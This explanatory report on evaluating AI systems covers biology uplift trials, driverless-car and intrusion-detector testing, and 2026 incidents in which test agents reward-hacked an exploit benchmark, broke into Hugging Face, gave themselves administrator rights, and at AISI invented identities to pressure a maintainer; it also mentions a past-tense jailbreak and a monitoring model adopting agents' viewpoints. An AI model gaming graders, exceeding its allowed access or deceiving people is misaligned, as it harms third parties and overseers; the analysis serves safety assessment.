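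The most careful measurements come from biology. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use such ability. Its 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, were given difficult questions and computer tasks. Some had access to several models and others had only the internet. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed, though the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nine in ten participants with models said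 they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

All of those tasks took place on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent).

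With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They later calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

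Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that laboratory work depends partly on skills people learn by watching.

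Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and a trained biologist might get much more out of them. Even so, the trial is good evidence against inferring danger directly from a test score, because models that did extremely well on virology questions made little measurable difference to whether beginners could do the work.

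A general-purpose model may know as much about biology as about hacking and still be far more useful to a hacker than to someone planning a biological attack, because computer crime has no laboratory stage to slow it down. Once a model has written working attack code, much of the job is done, and an agent can run the code as well. Nobody was misusing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in shows what a criminal with similar agents might achieve.

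### Unintended means to an assigned goal

Long before general-purpose models existed, software was finding unintended ways to score well, which developers call reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by going in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The program could only steer a boat in a game, so the fault harmed nobody.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident could do much more. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Under their instructions, they could use only one specified flaw in each test and would fail if they used any other route. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It had also switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

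Some of the tests were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. That group made up 93 per cent of the tests that agents later discussed with one another.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents made contact through the package store between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got onto the internet, found login credentials that users had left exposed, gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

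OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the tests online, while METR thinks they were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to generate the answer code for any test. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for a way to make cheating appear legitimate. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. If that is right, the agents could have passed by submitting the code they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

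METR's explanation draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which makes it the more detailed of the two on motive. But OpenAI supplied the records, set the period under investigation and could redact the published report. The three investigators also had only six days on site and relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Under either explanation, the agents went far outside their assignment to get a passing score on it.

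The agents attacked a company after OpenAI had set them to attack software, but similar behaviour had also occurred in training on ordinary office tasks. On 8 May an agent was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some linked files because it had no internet access. An ordinary spreadsheet program would have displayed an error message, but the agent tried to break into the package store to get the files. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, which offered no way to set the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. The grader rewarded agents for results like these, and OpenAI found that the behaviour became more common over one training run.

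The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a related problem on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run a challenge for agents on simulated computer networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

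AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that its agents could download tools, which meant they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI does not yet know how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the actions were not 19 separate incidents.

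In both incidents the model had a narrow assignment but broader abilities and connections. OpenAI's instructions described the permitted method for reaching a solution, but the models could still use other methods, and the connection to the package store remained open.

An intrusion detector can also learn the wrong behaviour. If its developers mistakenly reward it for reducing analysts' complaints, it might learn to give every connection a low score, which would let attackers through. That would be a serious failure, but the detector could not search for a password, write to an analyst or contact another detector, because it can only output a score. The alert sorter has similar limits only because of the vendor's filter. If the vendor connects the model to the web or lets it run commands, that protection is lost, even if the model is still used only to sort alerts.

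### One flaw in many products

Many companies build products on the same few general-purpose models. A flaw in one of these models may affect every product that uses it, and a vendor that rents the model usually has to wait for the provider to fix it. A widely used narrow system can also spread a fault, as Epic's sepsis model did when hundreds of hospitals relied on it, but the hospitals knew they were all using Epic's model to predict sepsis. Products built on one general-purpose model may do unrelated jobs in different industries, and their owners may not know that they share a model.

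A shared flaw is especially harmful when one product is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses one AI product to draft discharge letters and a second to check them. The first gets a dose wrong in one letter in 100, and the second misses one error in 20 (invented figures). If their mistakes are unrelated, one letter in 2,000 goes out with a wrong dose. But if both products use the same model, and the wrong doses come from an abbreviation it always misreads, the checker may miss all of them. One letter in 100 would then go out with a wrong dose, and the check would only give staff false confidence in the letters.

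The July incident gives some indirect evidence that copies of a model can fail together. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the improvised message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They also shared a test environment and read one another's messages, which explains some of the similarity in their behaviour. Separate products with different instructions and no shared message board might behave much less alike.

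METR's own investigation was closer to the example of the hospital's checker. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. METR used the same model to analyse the records and found that it often took on the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis, but it saw no instance of this. Another company's model might have judged the agents more strictly or made the same mistakes.

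Buying from a second provider may give less protection than expected. Most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, and OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current leading language models. An assessor should find out which model each product uses, particularly where one product checks another, but models with different names may still fail in related ways.

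### Generality, capability, autonomy and access

A weak general model without tools may be less dangerous than a strong narrow system, because danger also depends on capability, autonomy (how much a system does without a person approving each step) and access (what it can reach). These can vary separately from generality.

| System | Generality | Capability | Autonomy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
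| Small language model in a chat window | Wide | Passable at most tasks | Answers one request at a time | One user's screen |
| Drug-discovery model with its aim reversed | Molecules only | Strong at proposing toxic candidates | Searches for hours once started | A list for its user |
| Intrusion detector with a blocking rule | Scores only | Varies by network | Acts without approval | Can cut off connections |
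| OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 | Wide | Strong at attacking software | Some ran for days | Package store, then the internet |

The small language model is the least harmful of the four in most settings, even though it can do more kinds of task than the two narrow systems. A faulty detector could disconnect a hospital laboratory, and the drug-discovery model could help a chemist who wanted to make a poison.

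The 2026 incidents also help separate these factors. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. They were presumably general-purpose too, since the institute was testing agents that could plan and use tools. If so, generality does not explain why two models misbehaved and five did not. The cause might be differences in capability or training, or chance, since each model had few runs.

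OpenAI's evidence suggests that autonomy mattered. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. That model is comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. The 95 per cent figure is only rough evidence, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

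The instructions a model receives and its harness, the software that supplies them along with tools and memory, can greatly change how the model behaves without changing what it is able to do. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and harness from its commercial products. This could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. The figure comes from OpenAI, whose safeguards were in question, and METR did not check it. If it is accurate, most customers face a much smaller risk than the incident alone would suggest, though some attacks would still occur when a provider runs enough agents.

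Generality also added to the risk by giving the agents more kinds of means to choose from. The AISI agent's challenge concerned a computer network, but when the agent could not get its code accepted by technical means, it tried to persuade a human and invented people to argue for the code. A narrow program that could only find and exploit software flaws, with the same persistence and internet connection, might have done more damage to other computers, but it could not have used this kind of deception.

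## Testing a narrow system: driving and intrusion detection

A narrow system has one job, so its developers can define good performance and testers can check for it. Wang and colleagues list three advantages of testing this way: the test has an obvious target, it can cover the range of inputs the system will receive, and a second evaluator with the same data can repeat it.

Testers of driverless cars and intrusion detectors can follow the same procedure. They first write down the task, the conditions and how often the system may fail. They should set this failure limit before the test, because anyone who has seen the results will be tempted to choose a limit the system meets. They then run the system on data kept out of its training. Data from ordinary use contains few rare events and often no attempts to defeat the system, so testers have to create those cases themselves. Finally, someone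 has to argue that the evidence supports a particular use, because a result from one place may not hold in another, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

### Conditions and scenarios for a driverless car

A driverless car's operational design domain might cover surface streets in one city at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. Testers can then skip snow and mountain passes and compare the car with human drivers under the same conditions.

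Testing also has to cover what happens at the edge of the domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, describes the usual classification of automated vehicles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 4 vehicle can do all the driving under certain conditions, with no human supervision. If fog takes the car outside those conditions, nobody is ready to take over, so the car has to detect that it is leaving its domain and stop somewhere safe.

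Inside the domain, testers work through scenarios. ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, sets out a framework for doing this. A scenario might begin as a plain description, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Testers then turn it into numbers, including the speed of the car, the speed of the child, the distance between them, the light and the grip of the road. If each of these five can take ten values, one scenario produces 100,000 tests. A team with a dummy and a test track can run only a small fraction of them. Developers therefore run most scenarios in simulation and use the track to check that the simulated car's braking and sensing match the real car's.

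In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the first, which resembled a driving test, Autoware passed six of 14 set scenarios. They then put it in simulated everyday traffic and estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so we can infer little from this result about the cars now carrying passengers. It does show that this kind of test can identify a system that drives poorly before it is allowed on public roads.

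Simulation can also speed up the search for rare crashes. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure). If a developer simulates 1,000 of these cut-ins and the developer's car crashes in two, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is 0.002 × 1/100,000 per mile, or two per 100 million miles. Seeing two such crashes on real roads would take about 100 million miles of driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the simulated traffic to create dangerous situations made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

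The estimate above depends on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate it. If close cut-ins really happen every 20,000 miles, it is five times too low. The simulated drivers also have to behave like real ones, including drunk or lost ones. Testing also misses any situation that neither the testers nor the simulator produces. To catch the fault in the Cruise collision, for example, testers would have needed a scenario in which the car had already hit someone and could no longer see her.

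Some developers simulate crashes that have already happened. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. The second result is a better test of skill, because software in the first role can avoid many of these conflicts just by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights.

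### The safety case

A developer has to use all this to decide whether to release the car. In many industries, developers support such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace the methods behind safety cases to safety engineering, which began around 1950 with space flight and military equipment.

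For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that the car can carry passengers on certain streets, without a driver, at no unreasonable risk. The developer would support it with smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The car drives acceptably inside its domain (scenario tests, simulation and supervised driving).
- It notices when it is leaving the domain and stops safely (tests in fog, floods and roadworks).
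- No single broken part can cause a crash (fault analysis and tests with parts disabled).
- Remote staff can help a stranded car quickly enough (timed drills).

A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by asking whether the simulated pedestrians cross the road the way people in that city do.

Engineers find the faults to test by working in two directions. In fault tree analysis, they start from a hazard, such as the car driving into a crossing it should have seen, and work down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from one faulty part, such as a sensor covered in mud, and work up to its effect on the car. They also look for single causes that could disable several parts together, since a second camera adds little if low sun blinds both. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers have more recently had to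 consider systems that are dangerous even when every part works as intended. This matters for driving software, which can misjudge a situation without anything breaking.

Waymo says it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware before release. A new car has no crash record, so Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether the car is safe enough, then uses the crash record to check whether that decision was right.

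The weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. McDermid and colleagues note that industries generally require more independent scrutiny where a failure could do more harm. An assessor should ask who outside the project looked for flaws in the argument, and what the developer changed as a result.

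### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how long a car would have to be driven to test its safety by counting deaths.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving D miles without one is then e^(−rD). Testers want a distance so long that a car with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a fatal crash. If their car does complete it, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no worse than r. Setting e^(−rD) equal to 0.05 gives:

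D = −ln(0.05) / r

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so r is 1.09 × 10^-8:

D = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they reached the same figure with a slightly different formula, the binomial. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

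The current death rate barely changes the answer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which gives a test of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which gives 303 million miles, since the test gets longer as human driving gets safer. The yearly figure is better to use because the death rate tends to be lower at the start of the year than in the rest of it.

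These distances apply only if nobody dies. After one fatal crash, testers would need 431 million miles at the 2025 rate to reach the same confidence, because the distance D must now satisfy e^(−rD)(1 + rD) = 0.05. Passing the test also shows only that a car is no worse than the average. Kalra and Paddock's estimates run to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the tester wants to show. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

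Testing for less serious outcomes takes far less driving because they are more common. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for its own cities and, for deaths, to NHTSA's national rate for 2025.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
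| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

Crash rates for humans and machines have to count the same thing. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own cars in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash figure would make a robotaxi look much worse than it was. NHTSA's death rate has a similar problem because it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, so 272 million miles is only a rough guide.

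### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the last row. That does not mean Waymo has nearly passed the test, because the company does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on them. The formula also assumes one constant rate, but Waymo's miles come from many software versions. They also come from cities whose death rates may differ from the national average.

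The evidence on injuries is much better. The latest peer-reviewed comparison by mileage appears to be Waymo's own, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of automated-vehicle companies. They calculated human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

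Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse.

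Waymo has continued the comparison on its website, where it reports that up to June 2026 its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had about 58. Nearly half of the cars' injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

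For a separate IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The cars were also rear-ended 40 per cent less often, which is evidence against the worry that they brake too abruptly for the drivers behind them.

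IIHS checked Waymo's analysis more than its data, since both studies rely on crash reports that Waymo wrote and mileage that Waymo supplied. A company that left out an injury crash would risk legal action, but Cruise did file a false report. Waymo is the only US operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the others.

Critics have raised several objections to the comparison itself.

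Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that human drivers are far too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car can therefore beat the average without driving as well as a careful person. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does have a stricter comparison from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those for all cars, and 90 per cent lower than those for cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment. The stricter comparison accounts for the age of the cars but still includes impaired and distracted drivers. An older study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark.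 They are a closer match for a taxi service, but the data covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles, too few to conclude much about serious injuries.

Another objection concerns unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The adjustment matters more for minor crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain IIHS's low figure.

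Robotaxis also often drive empty, which makes an injury less likely when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all US operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44 per cent when there was a passenger in the car. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo's best answer is that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82 per cent.

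Jang found problems in the federal data that could mislead any assessor. Towing, for example, is an unreliable sign of a serious crash, because operators collect an automated car that cannot drive itself away even if the damage is slight. This is why there were 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. The companies' written accounts also omit details. In 46 per cent of the crashes where the report form named a police agency, the account was so incomplete that Jang's method classified the crash as too minor to report to police.

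None of these objections comes close to cancelling a reduction of about 80 per cent in injuries, and even together they probably would not. They do limit where the result applies. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and the cities where it operates get little snow. The record is strong evidence about injuries on city streets in mild climates, but weak evidence about deaths, winter roads or any other company's cars.

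### Intrusion detection and the base rate

Driverless cars are hard to test because the worst outcome is rare. Test results for an intrusion detector are easy to misread because attacks are rare.

Suppose a network has one million events a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Its detector catches 99 per cent of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones (the false-positive rate).

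- True alarms: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 19.8 / 1,019.8 ≈ 1.9 per cent

A vendor can truthfully advertise a detector as 99.9 per cent accurate even when only about one in 50 of its alarms is a real attack. Accuracy is a useless measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998 per cent of events correctly.

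For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must not outnumber true ones, which requires a false-positive rate of 19.8 / 999,980, or about 1 in 50,000. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about 1 in 450,000.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the same base rate of 20 attack records in a million. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to avoid false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks. In the example, raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent would add one true alarm every five days, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 false alarms a day.

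The usual way of testing hides the problem. Suppose a researcher tests the same detector on 10,000 attack events and 10,000 harmless ones. It raises 9,900 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms are real, even though its two error rates are the same as before. An assessor can correct for this by repeating the calculation with the error rates from the test, the customer's own number of events and a realistic guess at the number of attacks.

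Axelsson's 20 records came from two attacks that left ten records each, and a security team usually needs to catch only one record to discover an attack. If detections were independent, a detector that caught 30 per cent of attack records would have a 97 per cent chance of flagging at least one of an attack's ten records. The team could then set a much stricter threshold and get fewer false alarms. In practice, the ten records may resemble one another, so a detector that misses one may miss them all.

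A second detector can also check the first detector's alarms. If it too catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, about ten false alarms a day remain, and two-thirds of the remaining alarms are real. As with the hospital products that draft and check discharge letters, this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes.

The formula from the driving test also shows how much data a tester needs here. Showing that the false-positive rate is no worse than 1 in 50,000 requires the detector to process about 150,000 harmless events without a false alarm. A busy network produces that many in a few hours. Showing that the detector catches at least 99 per cent of attacks requires it to catch 299 in a row. At two attacks a day that would take five months, and the tester would need another way to identify every attack, including those the detector missed.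 Researchers therefore usually stage their own attacks or use a public dataset that includes attacks staged by others.

### Flaws in the test data

For years, the most popular public data for testing intrusion detection came from exercises that the US military research agency DARPA sponsored in 1998 and 1999. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and launched attacks on it. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, found that a flaw in the simulation made many attacks easy to detect. Every internet packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router. In the simulation, the values 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic, while most ordinary traffic had 127 or 254. A program could find many attacks by reading this number, which had nothing to do with whether a real packet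 was dangerous.

Testing on held-out data would not have revealed this, because that data contained the same clue. Held-out data can also contain copies of training records, so a model that has memorised those records does well on the test. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee et al., 2009) found that about three-quarters of the records in a widely used dataset derived from the 1998 exercise were duplicates.

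Newer datasets have their own faults. CICIDS2017, from a Canadian university laboratory, became a standard replacement. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports errors in how the laboratory generated attacks, grouped packets into connections and labelled the results. Fixing them meant rebuilding or relabelling more than 20 per cent of the traffic records.

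Testing an intrusion detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on is a good way to find out whether it has learned about attacks or only about its training dataset. In *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) tested four kinds of model this way, using four datasets. The models were almost perfect when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but mostly did no better than chance on a different one.

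Work from 2025 suggests that the problem persists. Kostas, Just and Lones showed in *Individual Packet Features Are a Risk to Model Generalisation in ML-Based Intrusion Detection* that detectors which judge each packet separately can get misleadingly high scores and often fail on other datasets. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues studied the related task of identifying the application behind encrypted traffic. Developers had claimed up to 98 per cent accuracy for newer, larger models inspired by language models. Much of this accuracy came from shortcuts in how they had prepared the data, and the models did poorly once the researchers removed the shortcuts.

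An assessor should treat a score of 99 per cent on a public dataset as evidence only that the software runs, and should ask for results from a network the developers have never seen.

### New attacks and real networks

Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions even though researchers had published many good results. In *Outside the Closed World*, they pointed out that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples, but people hoped to use it to find attacks nobody had seen before. They also thought errors did more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Real network traffic also varies so much between hours and sites that unusual events are common, and most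 are harmless.

Companies have since adopted machine learning much more widely in security products, so the paper no longer describes the market accurately. Its explanation of why systems that do well in the laboratory disappoint in practice has held up well. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including ignoring the base rate and testing only in the laboratory, and found at least three in every paper.

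One of those mistakes is to ignore time. If a researcher shuffles a year of records and holds back a random fifth, the model trains on attacks from December and is tested on attacks from March. A detector in use can't learn from future attacks. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) found that this kind of error and unrealistic proportions of malicious software had inflated published results for programs that detect harmful Android apps. To avoid the timing error, researchers can train on everything up to a certain date, test only on what came later, and report the results month by month. Customers can then judge from how fast the results decline how often the detector will need retraining.

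Testers should also let someone attack the detector. An intruder can try to evade it by stealing data slowly, padding messages to a normal length or sending them through a service the company already uses. To make the test fair, testers should state what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get and which parts of the traffic they can change without spoiling the attack. The experience with KataGo suggests repeating the test after the vendor has fixed the weaknesses, with a new attacker who trains against the repaired version. AI agents that can write attack code, like those that broke into Hugging Face, may make any list of known attacks go out of date sooner.

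The best evidence comes from testing the detector on the customer's own network. For several weeks, it can read live traffic and record its scores without alerting anyone or blocking anything. Analysts then examine a sample of the alarms to estimate the false-positive rate, along with a random sample of traffic that raised none. During the trial, a hired team stages attacks at times the analysts don't know, to estimate roughly how many the detector catches. The test is incomplete because the hired team will not think of every attack, and an unknown intruder may already be on the network.

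The vendor can then make its own short safety case, for example that on this hospital's network, at this threshold, the detector raises at most 20 false alarms a day and catches nine in ten staged attacks of five named types. This is less impressive than "99.9 per cent accurate", but the hospital can check it and see that it does not cover a sixth type of attack or a new branch office.

### Why a bounded task is still expensive to test

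Because the task is bounded, people can agree on what counts as failure. An injury crash or a missed intrusion is a failure whoever built the system, and testers can compare results with a benchmark such as the human crash rate or the number of alarms an analyst can handle. This is why IIHS could check Waymo's results without seeing its software.

Narrow systems take a lot of work to test because of the environments they operate in. Teoh and colleagues had to read crash reports one at a time, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Testing an intrusion detector requires skilled analysts to label the traffic and skilled attackers to challenge the system, and much of that work has to be repeated for each new network.

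Safety evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. Waymo's cars had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026 and covered about 50 million more in the next three months. At that pace, a new software version would need about 16 months without a fatal crash to show that it was no more deadly than the average American driver, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. The company therefore has to rely partly on evidence from earlier versions and use scenario tests, simulation and the safety case to argue that its changes have not made the car more dangerous.

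## Testing a general-purpose model

Tests of driverless cars and intrusion detectors can be targeted, well scoped and reproducible because these systems are built for a specific purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a general-purpose model lack all three properties because the model has no fixed task.

Evaluators choose a general ability to test, such as reasoning, and write questions that they hope require it. Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on these questions and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", because the questions rarely resemble what people use the models for.

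Scoping the test is no easier. A language model accepts any text, and users keep finding new things to do with it.

Two evaluators can put the same questions to the same model and get different results because they worded the instructions differently, attached different tools or fine-tuned the model first. If they publish their full set-up, others can repeat the test. But the result holds for that set-up, and the next company to build on the model will probably use a different one.

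### Why an error bound doesn't cover new uses

Suppose a tester asks a language model 3,000 random questions from a tax helpline and finds no wrong answers. By the formula from the driving test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model gets at most one such question in 1,000 wrong.

After release, one question in ten turns out to be about something else, such as how to dispute a parking fine. The test gives no information about those questions, so the model might get all of them wrong. The highest overall error rate consistent with the bound is now:

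0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, or about one in ten.

Even if only one question in 100 is of a new kind, the limit is 1.1 per cent, eleven times the original figure. Testing more tax questions would not help, because it only shrinks the first term. The tester needs a sample of the new questions, but before release nobody knows what they will be or how many people will ask them.

Narrow systems have a milder version of this problem. A hospital that doubted Epic's sepsis model could repeat the test on its own patients, because the task was still to predict sepsis. Someone testing a language model for a new use may first have to work out what counts as a correct answer.

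The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random, but a person who wants to misuse a model chooses them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A tester who sampled thousands of present-tense requests could have seen the model refuse every one and missed this weakness.

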